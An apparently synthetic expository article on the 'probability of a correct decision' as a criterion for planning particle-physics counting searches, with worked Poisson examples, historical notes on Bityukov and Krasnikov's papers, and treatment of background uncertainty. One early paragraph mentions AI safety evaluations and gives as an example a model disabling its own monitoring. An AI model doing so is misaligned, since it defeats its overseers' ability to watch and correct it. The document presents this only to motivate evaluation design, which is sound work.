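# Probability of a correct decision as a criterion for planned particle-physics searches and AI evaluations

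## Hypothesis tests, error rates and counting searches

The probability of a correct decision is a figure of merit for planned experiments that will conclude either that an effect is present or that it is absent. It estimates how often that conclusion will be right. In *The probability of making a correct decision in hypotheses testing* (2003), Sergei Bityukov and Nikolai Krasnikov proposed it for particle physics, where planners have to compare designs years before data arrive.

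People who test AI systems also have to choose between planned tests. A capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something of concern, such as breaking into a protected computer network. A safety evaluation checks whether it behaves in ways its developer wants to rule out, such as disabling its own monitoring. Both end in a decision too, such as whether to release the model or add safeguards first.

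### Counting events

Physicists at a collider select collisions with a particular signature, such as two energetic photons, and call each one an event. Known processes produce some of these events, called the background. If the particle they are looking for exists, it produces additional events, called the signal. Often nobody can tell whether a given event is signal or background, so a counting search uses only the total number of events.

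Events arrive independently at a steady average rate, so the total count varies from run to run even when nothing else changes. The count follows a Poisson distribution. If its mean is λ, the probability of exactly n events is λⁿe^(−λ)/n!, and the typical fluctuation is √λ. With background alone, the mean is n_b, the expected number of background events. A new phenomenon adds n_s expected signal events, which raises the mean to n_s + n_b. Experimenters have to decide from a single observed count which of the two distributions produced it.

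Each mean is a cross section multiplied by an integrated luminosity. A cross section measures how likely a process is, expressed as an effective target area in picobarns (one picobarn is 10⁻³⁶ square centimetres). Integrated luminosity measures the amount of collision data in inverse picobarns, so the units cancel and the product is a number of events. In *Sensitivity of searches for new signals and its optimization*, Giovanni Punzi includes a third factor, the efficiency, which is the share of true signal events that pass the selection.

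In *Uncertainties and Discovery Potential in Planned Experiments*, Bityukov and Krasnikov use an example from the plans for CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The planned search was for a Higgs boson of 110 GeV decaying into two photons. (The Higgs boson discovered in 2012 has a mass of about 126 GeV.) With 30,000 inverse picobarns of data, the plans predicted 2,893 background events and 357 signal events, equivalent to effective cross sections of about 0.096 and 0.012 picobarns. With 20,000 inverse picobarns, they predicted 1,929 and 238. Signal and background both fall in proportion to the amount of data, but the fluctuation in the background falls only as the square root of that amount, so the signal is 6.6 times the fluctuation in the longer run and 5.4 times in the shorter one.

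### Threshold, false alarms and misses

A much smaller search shows the error rates more clearly. Suppose n_b = 4 and n_s = 6, so the count averages 4 without a signal and 10 with one. Before looking at the data, the experimenters fix a threshold, the lowest count at which they will report a signal. (Some papers instead quote the highest count that does not trigger a report, which is one lower.) The false-alarm rate is the chance that they report a signal when there is none. The miss rate is the chance that they fail to report one that exists, and power is one minus the miss rate. Summing the Poisson probabilities on either side of the threshold gives all three.

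| Report a signal at | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 events or more | 37% | 2.9% | 97% |
| 7 events or more | 11% | 13% | 87% |
| 9 events or more | 2.1% | 33% | 67% |
| 12 events or more | 0.09% | 70% | 30% |
| 18 events or more | 0.000025% | 98.6% | 1.4% |

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. Lowering both at once requires more data or a cleaner selection. The error rates change in steps because counts are whole numbers. For example, a threshold of eight gives a false-alarm rate of 5.1%. If the limit is 5%, the threshold has to go up to nine, which raises the miss rate from 22% to 33%.

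The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a standard reference in the field, follows textbooks in calling a false alarm a type-I error, with probability α, and a miss a type-II error, with probability β. In this convention, the hypothesis under test is "background only". Bityukov and Krasnikov instead test the hypothesis that new physics is present, so their α is the miss rate and their β is the false-alarm rate. The two conventions are easy to confuse when reading their formulas alongside a textbook.

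### Why a simple cut-off is the best rule

A threshold is only one possible rule. The experimenters could instead report a signal for counts between 8 and 15, or only for even counts. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from a 1933 paper by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, identifies the most powerful rule with a given false-alarm rate. Under that rule, they report a signal exactly when the likelihood ratio exceeds some constant. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the signal exists, divided by its probability under background alone.

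The lemma makes sense if one thinks of a fixed limit on the false-alarm probability. Adding a result to the "report" list raises both the false-alarm probability and the power. In the small example, adding a count of 12 raises the false-alarm probability by 0.064 percentage points and the power by 9.5 points, while adding a count of 5 raises them by 15.6 and 3.8 points. To get the most power within the limit, one first adds the results that give the most power per unit of false-alarm probability, and continues until the limit is reached.

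For a Poisson count the factorials cancel, and the ratio is (1 + n_s/n_b)ⁿ e^(−n_s). Its logarithm, which the Particle Data Group gives as n ln(1 + n_s/n_b) − n_s, increases linearly with n. In the example, each extra event multiplies the ratio by 2.5, taking it from 0.6 at six events to 1.5 at seven. Because the ratio always rises with the count, reporting when the ratio is large is equivalent to reporting when the count is large. Once planners fix the false-alarm rate, the cut-off depends only on n_b, so the same rule is best for any signal size.

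However, the lemma covers only hypotheses with no adjustable parameters, as Robert Cousins's *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) stress. Both n_b and n_s must be known, which in practice they seldom are.

### Sigmas and the five-sigma convention

The p-value is the probability that background alone would produce a count at least as high as the one observed. Physicists usually convert it to a significance, the number of standard deviations (sigmas) above the mean at which a bell curve's upper tail has an area equal to the p-value. Twelve events on an expected background of 4 have a p-value of 0.0009, or 3.1 sigma. Blennow, Coloma and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the sensitivity of oscillation experiments to the neutrino mass ordering*, instead count both tails, as neutrino physicists often do. Three sigma then corresponds to 0.27%, compared with 0.13% under the one-sided convention.

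By convention rather than derivation from first principles, a discovery needs five sigma, a one-sided p-value of about 2.9 in ten million. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace this threshold to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who wanted to know why so many newly claimed particles kept disappearing. Physicists then looked for particles as bumps in histograms, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce several four-sigma bumps every year, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. Part of the problem was that physicists judged bumps by eye. A program from the same period hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones with no particle in them, and its first user picked two of the simulated histograms as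 significant and missed the real one.

The threshold began as a rough correction for looking in very many places, but it is now used far more widely. Cousins complains in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) that using a single level for every search ignores how surprising each claim would be. In *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013), Louis Lyons lists the usual justifications, including past false discoveries, underestimated errors and the embarrassment of a retraction, and calls them "not very convincing". The convention is still in use, so planners have to work with it.

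Excluding a signal takes much less evidence than discovering one. Physicists exclude a proposed signal when a count as low as theirs would have had less than a 5% chance if the signal were real. Grosso and colleagues say the standards differ because a false discovery can send a whole field in the wrong direction, whereas somebody will probably find a wrongly excluded particle later. A count that meets neither standard gives no verdict. In the small example, 18 or more events would be a discovery and 4 or fewer an exclusion, and if the signal is real the count will fall in between about 96% of the time. The probability of a correct decision is defined without this middle range, so every count must lead to one verdict or the other.

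### Statistical and systematic uncertainty

The error rates so far reflect statistical uncertainty, the scatter of a random count around a known mean. Systematic uncertainty is uncertainty about the test itself, such as not knowing the true background rate, and repeating the same test does not average it away.

Lyons (2012), in *Discovery or fluke*, gives the example of an underground dark matter detector that records 16 events when 3.1 are expected from background. Background alone would produce 16 or more events about once in five million experiments, which is enough for five sigma. But the background comes partly from radioactive contaminants in and around the detector, whose concentration is not well known. If the true expected background is 4.4 events, the chance of 16 or more rises to about one in 64,000, and the same 16 events reach only 4.2 sigma. Lyons puts the increase in probability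 at a factor of 100; the exact Poisson sum gives about 80.

More running time does not help here and can make a false discovery more likely. If the same detector ran a hundred times longer, the experimenters would expect 310 background events, with a fluctuation of about 18. If the contaminants actually produced 440, the excess of 130 would be more than seven times the fluctuation, and the experimenters would wrongly announce dark matter. A separate measurement of the background does help. Canonero and Cowan (2026), in *Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty*, treat the common case in which experimenters estimate n_b from a second count, taken where they believe there is no signal.

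Glen Cowan's *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) grants that doubt about the background model is one reason people want a high significance threshold, but points out that the significance is not designed to compensate for errors in the model. I therefore think it is too generous to treat the gap between three sigma and five as room for such errors.

### Before there is a count

Bityukov and Krasnikov call the difference between planned and finished experiments "crucial". A finished experiment has one observed count, and its p-value follows directly. A planned one has only the expected counts n_b and n_s. In the small example, a real signal could easily produce anything from 5 to 16 events, with a significance anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4 sigma, so any one of those values gives little information about the experiment. The planner has to add up the probabilities of all the counts that would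 lead to each verdict, once under background alone and once under signal plus background.

Physicists are planning many such searches now. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, switched the machine off on June 29, 2026 for an upgrade that should raise its luminosity to as much as ten times the original design value. CERN expects to restart it in 2030. Until then, physicists can only plan the searches that depend on the new data, using pairs of expected event counts.

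Planners can summarize the two distributions in several ways. Many quote the expected significance, the median number of sigmas if the signal exists. Bityukov and Krasnikov also compute the discovery probability, which is the power of the search when its false-alarm rate is held at or below the five-sigma level. For the small example, that means a threshold of 18 events and a discovery probability of 1.4%. For the Higgs search at CMS, they found 93% with the larger amount of data and 60% with the smaller. They suggest picturing a hundred identical CMS detectors in a world where that Higgs boson exists. With the larger data set, 93 of them would announce a discovery and the other seven would have to keep running.

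## Computing the probability of a correct decision

A discovery probability of 93% is the chance of claiming a discovery if the particle exists. Reporting nothing when the particle does not exist is also a correct decision. The probability of a correct decision includes both cases and equals one minus the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

### The procedure

For now, suppose the planners know n_s and n_b exactly. The calculation then has four steps.

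1. For every possible count n, work out two Poisson probabilities: one with mean n_b, for background alone, and one with mean n_s + n_b, for signal plus background.
2. Find the cut-off n_c, the highest count that is at least as probable under background alone. It is the integer part of n_s / (ln(n_s + n_b) − ln n_b). The verdict is "signal" for counts above n_c and "no signal" for the rest.
3. Add up the signal-plus-background probabilities of the counts from 0 to n_c. This is the miss rate. Add up the background-only probabilities of all higher counts. This is the false-alarm rate.
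4. Average the two rates and subtract the average from one.

The cut-off can be derived by starting from the rule "always report a signal", which has a false-alarm rate of 100% and a miss rate of zero, so the average of the two is 50%. Each one-count increase in the threshold stops one more count from being reported as a signal. This lowers the false-alarm rate by that count's probability under background alone and raises the miss rate by its probability under signal plus background. The average falls as long as the first probability is larger and then rises, so the best threshold is where the two are equal. Setting them equal gives n_bⁿ e^(−n_b) = (n_s + n_b)ⁿ e^(−(n_s + n_b)), since the factorials cancel, and taking logarithms gives the formula in step 2.

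Bityukov and Krasnikov call this the equal-probability test. In terms of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, experimenters report a signal when the likelihood ratio exceeds one. For the small search with n_b = 4 and n_s = 6, the formula gives 6/ln 2.5 = 6.5, so n_c is 6 and they report a signal at seven events or more. At this threshold, the error rates are 11% and 13%, and the probability of a correct decision is 0.88.

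The method also works for distributions other than Poisson, including those with several measured quantities. The rule is to report a signal whenever the result is more probable if the signal exists than if it does not.

Readers checking these steps against the 2003 paper will find that its null hypothesis is "new physics is present", so "power" there means the probability of correctly reporting that there is no signal. *The use of statistical methods for the search for new physics* (2011), a Russian-language review, uses the textbook convention.

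### The example with 11 background events

Bityukov and Krasnikov illustrate the method with n_b = 11 and n_s = 10.61, so the count averages 11 without a signal and 21.61 with one. The formula gives 10.61/0.675 = 15.7, and the integer part is 15. A count of 15 has a probability of 5.3% under background alone and 3.3% with the signal. A count of 16 is more likely with the signal (4.5%) than under background alone (3.7%), so it is the first count that leads to a report.

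| Report a signal at | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | One minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 events or more | 21.9% | 3.3% | 0.874 |
| 15 events or more | 14.6% | 5.6% | 0.899 |
| 16 events or more | 9.3% | 8.9% | 0.909 |
| 17 events or more | 5.6% | 13.4% | 0.905 |
| 18 events or more | 3.2% | 19.0% | 0.889 |

The probability of a correct decision is the largest value in the last column, 0.909. Moving the threshold by one event in either direction lowers this value by about one percentage point or less, although it changes the individual error rates a good deal.

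The papers give the critical value in this example as 16, but their formula gives 15. The confusion probably comes from a footnote in *On Observability of Signal over Background* (Bityukov and Krasnikov, 1998), which defines the critical value as the first count where signal plus background is at least as probable as background alone, here 16. The later formulas use the same name for the highest count that does not trigger a report, which is 15. In 2002 Bityukov and Krasnikov wrote that 16 or fewer events would exclude the signal, which, taken literally, corresponds to the row for 17 or more events.

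The signal size shows that they actually used a cut-off of 15. They chose 10.61 as the smallest signal for which wrong decisions would be at most a tenth as frequent as right ones. With a cut-off of 15, the ratio of wrong to right decisions is 0.0999 for a signal of 10.61 and 0.1001 for a signal of 10.60, so 10.61 is the smallest signal, to two decimals, that meets this requirement. With a cut-off of 16, the ratio for a signal of 10.61 would be 0.105, which is too high.

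Their 2002 table also gives error rates of 0.08 and 0.11 for this example, but the exact sums are 0.089 and 0.093. No threshold gives 11% false alarms on a background of 11, as the table above shows. The same row of their table lists a false-alarm rate of 0.09 for a second signal, of 10.80 events. The false-alarm rate depends only on the background and the threshold, which are the same for both signals, so the 0.11 must be a mistake.

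### What the number measures

Bityukov and Krasnikov also write the average error rate as (1 − D)/2, where D is the probability of a count of n_c or lower under background alone minus its probability with the signal added. In the example, D is 0.907 − 0.089 = 0.818, which gives an average of 0.091 as before.

D is a standard quantity that the paper does not name. The total variation distance between two hypotheses is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of outcomes. The counts from 0 to n_c are exactly those that are at least as probable under background alone. Leaving one of them out would make the difference smaller or leave it unchanged, and so would adding a higher count. No other set does better, so D is the total variation distance, and

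probability of a correct decision = (1 + total variation distance)/2.

The probability of a correct decision therefore ranges from one half to one. If the two distributions are identical, the distance between them is zero and the decision is no better than a coin toss. If they do not overlap, the distance and the probability are both one. Two Poisson distributions always overlap at least a little, so the probability in a counting search is always below one.

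The scale runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (certainty), so a planned search at 0.55 is barely better than a coin toss. The search in the example, at 0.909, is about 82% of the way from 0.5 to 1.

The identity also means that the criterion depends only on the two distributions, not on any particular threshold. No rule for deciding from the count can have an average error rate below (1 − D)/2. To go below that limit, the planners have to change the experiment, for example by collecting more data or by recording a property of each event as well as counting it.

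### Does it matter which hypothesis is true?

Bityukov and Krasnikov count it as an advantage that their figure does not depend on which hypothesis one calls the null. Swapping the labels swaps the two error rates, so their average stays the same.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that a wrong verdict is equally likely whether or not the new physics exists. This holds only when the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. The paper defines the criterion with an equal-tailed test, whose threshold makes the two rates equal, and then uses the equal-probability test as a good approximation to it. But counts are whole numbers, so usually no threshold makes the rates equal.

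With 11 background events the two error rates happen to be close. They are far apart in another case from the same 2002 table by Bityukov and Krasnikov, where n_b = 2 and n_s = 5.54. The formula gives a threshold of five events, and the exact rates are 5.3% for false alarms and 12.9% for misses. The probability of a correct decision is again 0.909, but the experiment would be right 94.7% of the time if there is no signal and only 87.1% of the time if there is one. Lowering the threshold to four events reverses the imbalance, with 14.3% false alarms and 5.8% misses, and reduces the probability of a correct decision to 0.900.

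The algebra in the 2003 paper allows for this with an error term equal to half the difference between the two rates, which is 3.8 percentage points here and vanishes only if the rates are equal. So the two experiments, with backgrounds of 2 and 11, have the same score but quite different strengths. Someone who mainly fears missing a real effect should prefer the one with a background of 11.

The value 0.909 is an average that weights the two hypotheses equally. It would be the share of correct decisions over many such searches if the effect existed in half of them. A planner who assumes different odds, or who considers one error worse than the other, needs different weights and a different threshold. When the counts are small, I would also print the two error rates next to the criterion, since they take only one line and can't be read off the average.

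### A formula with two square roots

For larger counts there is a shortcut, which Bityukov and Krasnikov, in *New Physics Discovery Potential in Future Experiments*, derived in 1998. They replace each Poisson distribution by a bell curve with the same mean and variance. The standard deviations are then σ₁ = √n_b and σ₂ = √(n_s + n_b). A threshold x gives equal error rates when it lies equally many standard deviations above the lower mean and below the upper one:

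(x − σ₁²)/σ₁ = (σ₂² − x)/σ₂.

The solution is x = σ₁σ₂, and at that point both sides equal σ₂ − σ₁. Each error rate is therefore the area of a bell curve's tail beyond σ₂ − σ₁ standard deviations. If Φ(z) is the normal cumulative probability, the area to the left of z, then

probability of a correct decision ≈ Φ(√(n_s + n_b) − √n_b).

In the example, the square roots are 4.649 and 3.317. They differ by 1.332, and Φ(1.332) is 0.909, the same as the exact value to three decimals. The threshold is 15.4, which correctly falls between 15 and 16.

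(The 1998 papers describe x as the point where the two curves cross. For bell curves of different widths that is not quite right. In the example they cross at 15.9, while 15.4 is the point with equal tails. The difference hardly affects the result.)

The approximation holds up well even for small counts. The table compares it with exact sums.

| n_b | n_s | Exact value | Square-root formula |
|---|---|---|---|
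| 2 | 2 | 0.719 | 0.721 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.880 | 0.877 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.929 | 0.926 |
| 11 | 10.61 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

Bityukov and Krasnikov's formula is more accurate than they suggest. For n_s = n_b = 25, they compare the exact sum of the two error rates, 3.8%, with an asymptotic value of 1.24%, and call such deviations essential. But the 1.24% applies to the limiting case where the background is much larger than the signal. With n_s = n_b = 25, the formula also gives 3.8%.

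The formula is inaccurate when errors are very rare. For n_b = 1 and n_s = 26, the exact average error rate is about 8 in a million, and the formula gives 14 in a million. In both cases the probability of a correct decision rounds to 1.0000, so the difference matters only when comparing searches that are all nearly certain to be right.

Planners can also solve the formula for the signal needed to reach a target probability. If z is the number of standard deviations for which Φ(z) equals the target, then n_s ≈ z² + 2z√n_b. For a target of 0.95, z is 1.645, and a background of 11 events requires a signal of 13.6. Direct Poisson sums in the same 1998 paper give 13.62. For a background of one event, the formula gives 6.0, and the exact answer is 6.02.

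Signal and background both grow in proportion to the running time, so the difference between the square roots grows as the square root of the running time. The search in the example would need about one and a half times the data to reach a 0.95 probability of a correct decision, and about three times to reach 0.99.

### From overlap to correct decisions

The proposal took five years to reach this form, during which "probability of correct decision" referred to two different numbers.

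This approach began with *Towards the Observation of Signal over Background in Future Experiments* (Bityukov and Krasnikov, 1998), which plotted the two distributions on the same axes for a planned search for sleptons, hypothetical partners of the electron and its relatives, with 53 background and 51 signal events. Bityukov and Krasnikov measured the overlapping area under the curves and called it κ. They wanted to replace two ratios that physicists used as the significance of a planned search, n_s/√n_b and n_s/√(n_s + n_b), which disagree when signal and background are of similar size. They proposed √(n_s + n_b) − √n_b, the quantity inside Φ above.

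The overlap κ equals the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate at the equal-probability cut-off. In 1998, κ was interpreted as the probability that standard physics can imitate new physics. But the miss rate applies only if the signal exists and the false-alarm rate only if it does not, so their sum is not the probability of a wrong decision. When the two distributions are identical, κ equals one, which would mean that every decision is wrong, even though a coin toss would be right half the time. A 2003 revision corrected this by dividing κ by two.

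Later in 1998 Bityukov and Krasnikov tried another correction, κ/(2 − κ), which is the area under both curves divided by the area under at least one of them. Each curve has an area of one and they overlap by κ, so together they cover 2 − κ. Bityukov and Krasnikov later called one minus this fraction the distinguishability of the hypotheses. It is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions that do not overlap.

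The fraction is also simply the ratio of wrong decisions to right ones, as the 2003 paper mentions. In the example, there are 9.1 wrong decisions for every 90.9 right ones, so the fraction is 0.10, the distinguishability is 0.90, and the probability of a correct decision is 0.91. If p is the probability of a correct decision, the distinguishability is 2 − 1/p.

In 1998 and 2002 they used these measures to define the smallest signal that a planned experiment could exclude with 90% confidence, and this limit depended on the measure chosen. With 11 background events, the limit is 13.6 signal events if κ is kept to at most 0.10, 10.6 if κ/(2 − κ) is, and about 10.1 if the average error rate is. They had noticed in 1998 that the limits based on κ/(2 − κ) were close to those from an existing method by Hernández, Navas and Rebecchi.

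At a CERN workshop, Bityukov and Krasnikov (2000), in *On Observability of Signal Over Background*, recommended the equal-probability test for planned searches and also considered the discovery probability. In 2002 the discovery probability was their main measure. That year, an appendix to Bityukov's *On the Signal Significance in the Presence of Systematic and Statistical Uncertainties* used "probability of correct decision" to mean the distinguishability. The 2003 paper instead used the term for the average-based figure and kept distinguishability as a separate measure. In *Distinguishability of hypotheses*, Bityukov and Krasnikov (2004) discussed how the two measures differ.

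*On the distinguishability of histograms* (Bityukov, Krasnikov and colleagues, 2013) nevertheless returns to the old usage. The paper compares histograms from two periods of running to tell when a detector has started to behave differently. It simulates 5,000 comparisons in which both histograms came from the same source and 5,000 in which the second was distorted. A test based on chi-squared, a common measure of mismatch, gave 457 false alarms and 673 misses. That is 1,130 errors in 10,000 decisions, so 88.7% were correct. The paper instead reports the distinguishability, 87.26%, as the "probability of correct decision".

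Distinguishability always rises with the probability of a correct decision, so both rank any set of experiments in the same order. In the histogram study, a second test, which uses the mean and spread of the bin-by-bin differences, scores higher on both measures, with 94.2% correct decisions and a distinguishability of 93.9%. The two measures are almost equal near one, but a search that is right 60% of the time has a distinguishability of only 0.33. This difference matters when someone reads a single number from one of these papers as a frequency.

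### Who used it

Collider physicists adopted the square-root formula more readily than the criterion. In the *Tevatron-for-LHC Report*, a study for ATLAS, the LHC's other large general-purpose detector, estimated which kinds of Z′ boson (a hypothetical heavier version of the Z boson) the collider could discover. It used √(n_s + n_b) − √n_b on the grounds that this is "supposed to be more realistic" than the usual ratios. Because Φ is an increasing function, ranking searches by this quantity is nearly the same as ranking them by the probability of a correct decision, but the study treated it as a significance.

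CMS, whose Higgs search had been an early example, also continued to plan in sigmas. The *CMS Physics Technical Design Report, Volume II*, has an appendix on estimators of significance for future experiments, which starts from the number of standard deviations by which a signal exceeds the background. In the CMS note *Expected Signal Observability at Future Experiments*, Bartsch and Quast (2005) asked for the best possible separation between the two hypotheses, which is similar to the aim of the 2003 proposal, but they too recommended a significance, one based on likelihoods.

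No collider experiment seems to have adopted the criterion itself for planning its searches, probably in large part because of the five-sigma convention. In the example, the best threshold by this criterion would produce a false alarm in 9% of experiments without a signal, and no collaboration would announce a new particle with a false-alarm rate that high. Bityukov and his colleagues found a more natural use in equipment monitoring, where a false alarm only means that someone has to check the detector.

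## Adding uncertainty in signal and background

The value of 0.909 for the search with 11 background events assumes that the planners know both expected counts exactly. In practice they estimate the counts, and the possible error depends on the source of each estimate. Physicists have no settled vocabulary for these uncertainties. Sinervo (2003), in *Definition and Treatment of Systematic Uncertainties in High Energy Physics and Astrophysics*, found few formal definitions and much ambiguity about what counts as systematic. Sorting the uncertainties by source is more useful than deciding which are systematic, because an expected count from a limited simulation, from a theoretical calculation with missing terms, or from a measurement in data that contain no signal requires a different calculation in each case.

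### Expected counts from a finite simulation

Planners usually simulate collisions and count how many pass the selection, and this count fluctuates just as a real one would. Suppose they simulate m times as much data as the experiment will record, and N background events pass. They estimate the expected background as N/m, but the true mean λ could be somewhat higher or lower. Bityukov and Krasnikov describe this uncertainty with a gamma distribution, whose density, m^(N+1) λ^N e^(−mλ)/N!, peaks at N/m and narrows as m increases.

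To predict the count in the real experiment, they average the Poisson probabilities over this gamma distribution. The result is a negative binomial distribution:

probability of n events = C(N + n, n) · m^(N+1) / (m + 1)^(N+n+1),

where C(N + n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items out of N + n. Its mean is (N + 1)/m and its variance is 1 + 1/m times the mean, so it is wider than a Poisson distribution with the same mean. The planners do the same for signal plus background, add up the probabilities on either side of the cut-off, and average the two error rates as before.

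The table applies this to the search with n_b = 11 and n_s = 10.61, in which a signal is reported at 16 or more events. The values are for simulated counts that come out in the expected proportions.

| Simulated data | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Probability of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount as the real data | 22.1% | 14.0% | 0.819 |
| 10 times the real data | 10.8% | 9.6% | 0.898 |
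| Unlimited | 9.3% | 8.9% | 0.909 |

With a hundred times the real data, the value is 0.908. (In the first row, a threshold of 17 would do slightly better, at 0.822, because the wider distributions cross at a higher count.)

If the simulation contains m times as much data as the experiment will record, both variances increase by the factor 1 + 1/m in the bell-curve approximation. This reduces sensitivity as much as discarding a fraction 1/(m + 1) of the real data, which is half for m = 1 and 9% for m = 10.

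The false-alarm rate rises more than the miss rate in the first row partly because the predicted background is 12 events, not 11. The extra event comes from a uniform prior, which assumes that all values of λ were equally plausible before the simulation. An identity between Poisson sums and gamma integrals does not rule out all other priors, although Bityukov and Krasnikov argue that it does. Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker point out in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance* that a uniform prior reproduces the standard upper limits on a Poisson mean, but a prior proportional to 1/λ reproduces the lower limits. With m = 10, the choice of prior shifts the predicted background by only 0.1 events, so it seldom matters.

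This treatment fits when the only uncertainty comes from the size of the simulated sample. Simulating more events reduces that uncertainty but can take a long time. Before the LHC started, Cranmer estimated in *Statistical Challenges for Searches for New Physics at the LHC* that ten million fully simulated events would take about a month on computers around the world. More simulated events also don't correct a wrong cross section in the simulation.

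### Backgrounds known only to lie in a range

Theorists calculate a cross section as a series of successively smaller corrections, and they can seldom calculate more than the first few. When Bityukov and Krasnikov were writing, the first correction (called one-loop) typically changed cross sections at the LHC by around half, and for most reactions nobody had calculated the next one. Bityukov and Krasnikov used the size of the last known correction as a guide to the size of the next. The true expected background then lies between n_b and n_b(1 + δ).

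A missing term in a calculation does not fluctuate from one experiment to the next. In the 2002 paper, Bityukov and Krasnikov concluded that planners can say nothing about how likely the different values in the range are: "Such distribution is absent." They therefore used the worst case. They calculated the false-alarm rate with the highest background, n_b(1 + δ), and the miss rate with the lowest, so that signal plus background averages n_s + n_b. The cut-off becomes

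n_c = integer part of (n_s − δn_b) / (ln(n_s + n_b) − ln(n_b(1 + δ))).

This formula is the earlier one with the background raised by δn_b and the signal reduced by the same amount. It requires δn_b to be smaller than n_s, and it gives the worst-case probability of a correct decision.

| δ | Highest background | Report a signal at | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
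| 0 | 11 | 16 events or more | 9.3% | 8.9% | 0.909 |
| 0.25 | 13.75 | 18 events or more | 15.5% | 19.0% | 0.827 |
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 19 events or more | 30.0% | 25.8% | 0.721 |

Raising the threshold makes false alarms much less common. If the experimenters kept it at 16 events, the false-alarm rate would be 31% with a background of 13.75 events and 58% with a background of 16.5.

The worst-case value of 0.827 is a guaranteed minimum, but a rather loose one, because the experiment's true performance would be higher at any single background. The worst case combines a high background for false alarms with a low one for misses, but the background is the same whether or not the new particle exists. With δ = 0.25 and a threshold of 18, the probability of a correct decision would be 0.889 if the true background were 11, and 0.884 if it were 13.75.

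Uncertainty in the signal works the same way, but only the lower end of the range matters. If the true signal might be larger than n_s, the worst case is still n_s. If it might be 20% smaller, the planners should use 8.49 events instead of 10.61, which lowers the value from 0.91 to about 0.86 even with a perfectly known background.

Planners can also choose a worst-case value and calculate how accurate the theory has to be to achieve it. To keep the value at 0.80 in this example, theorists would have to guarantee that the true background is at most about 30% above their estimate.

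The discovery probability is much more sensitive to δ. The 2002 paper uses the example of a search with n_s = n_b = 100, typical of searches for supersymmetry, which predicts a heavier partner for each known particle. The table below gives the thresholds and discovery probabilities from exact Poisson sums, with worst-case values for comparison.

| δ | Events needed for five sigma | Discovery probability | Worst-case value |
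|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 155 | 99.96% | 0.99998 |
| 0.1 | 167 | 99.2% | 0.9999 |
| 0.25 | 186 | 84.8% | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 216 | 13.7% | 0.97 |

These discovery probabilities agree with the text of the 2002 paper. A table in that paper gives slightly higher values, such as 86.4% and 15.3% in the last two rows, which correspond to thresholds one event lower. At those thresholds, the false-alarm rate would slightly exceed the five-sigma limit.

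The effect is stronger when the signal is small compared with the background. For 200 signal events on a background of 1,000, a δ of only 0.1 cuts the discovery probability from about 87% to about 2%, because the possible extra background is half as large as the signal.

### Backgrounds measured in a control sample

Experimenters can estimate the background n_b from a control sample, a second set of events that contains no signal. They often take these events at particle masses just above and below the one under study. If the control sample is expected to contain τ times as much background as the main sample, they estimate n_b by dividing the control count by τ. The standard deviation of this estimate is σ_b = √(n_b/τ), so a larger control sample gives a more precise estimate.

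The true background is then a nuisance parameter, a quantity that affects the result but that nobody set out to measure. There are two common ways to deal with it:

- **Averaging.** Experimenters calculate the p-value for each possible background and average the results, giving more weight to backgrounds that fit the control count. Robert Cousins and Virgil Highland recommended this approach in 1992 for a related problem, setting upper limits when the normalization of an experiment is uncertain.
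- **Profiling.** Experimenters give each hypothesis the background that fits both counts best under that hypothesis, and then compare how well the two hypotheses fit.

In *Frequentist Hypothesis Testing with Background Uncertainty*, Cranmer gives an example where the control measurement indicates 100 background events with an uncertainty of 5%. Under profiling, a discovery needs 167 events. If the experimenters see exactly 167 and assume there is no signal, the best-fitting background is 117. That is well above the 100 they measured, and 167 is still far too many events for it. The two discrepancies together amount to five sigma. Averaging over a bell curve requires only 161 events. If the background really is 100 and there is no signal, about 95% of the counts that reach 161 would fall short of 167.

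The lower threshold is too lenient. A test should hold its false-alarm rate to the five-sigma level whatever the true background is. In a later paper, Cranmer measured how often several methods fail, using a true background of 100 events and a control sample as large as the main one, which made the background uncertainty 10%.

| Treatment of the background | Events needed for "five sigma" | True significance |
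|---|---|---|
| Ignore the uncertainty | 150 | 3.1 sigma |
| Average over a bell curve | 178 | 4.2 sigma |
| Average over a gamma distribution | 185 | 5.0 sigma |
| Profile | 185 | 5.0 sigma |

Physicists commonly used the bell-curve average, which at 4.2 sigma gives false alarms almost fifty times as often as it should. Its tails are too thin, so it gives too little weight to the possibility that the control count came out low by chance and the true background is much higher.

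The gamma average does better because it gives the same p-value as an exact test, as Cousins and colleagues prove. If there is only background, each event falls in the main sample with probability 1/(1 + τ), like the toss of a weighted coin, so experimenters can test exactly whether too many events fell there. Bityukov used the gamma average formula, with m in place of τ, for the false-alarm rate with a finite simulation. A simulated background sample is in effect a control sample. If it is the same size as the planned data, it raises the five-sigma threshold on a background of 100 from 155 events to 185.

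The choice of method matters most when the control sample is small. In one test case from Cousins and colleagues, the main sample has 200 events and the control sample, which should contain a tenth as much background, has 10. The estimated background in the main sample is therefore 100 events, with an uncertainty of 32%. The exact test gives 2.2 sigma, profiling gives 2.4 and the bell-curve average gives 2.9. Ignoring the uncertainty gives 8.8 sigma, which would easily count as a discovery.

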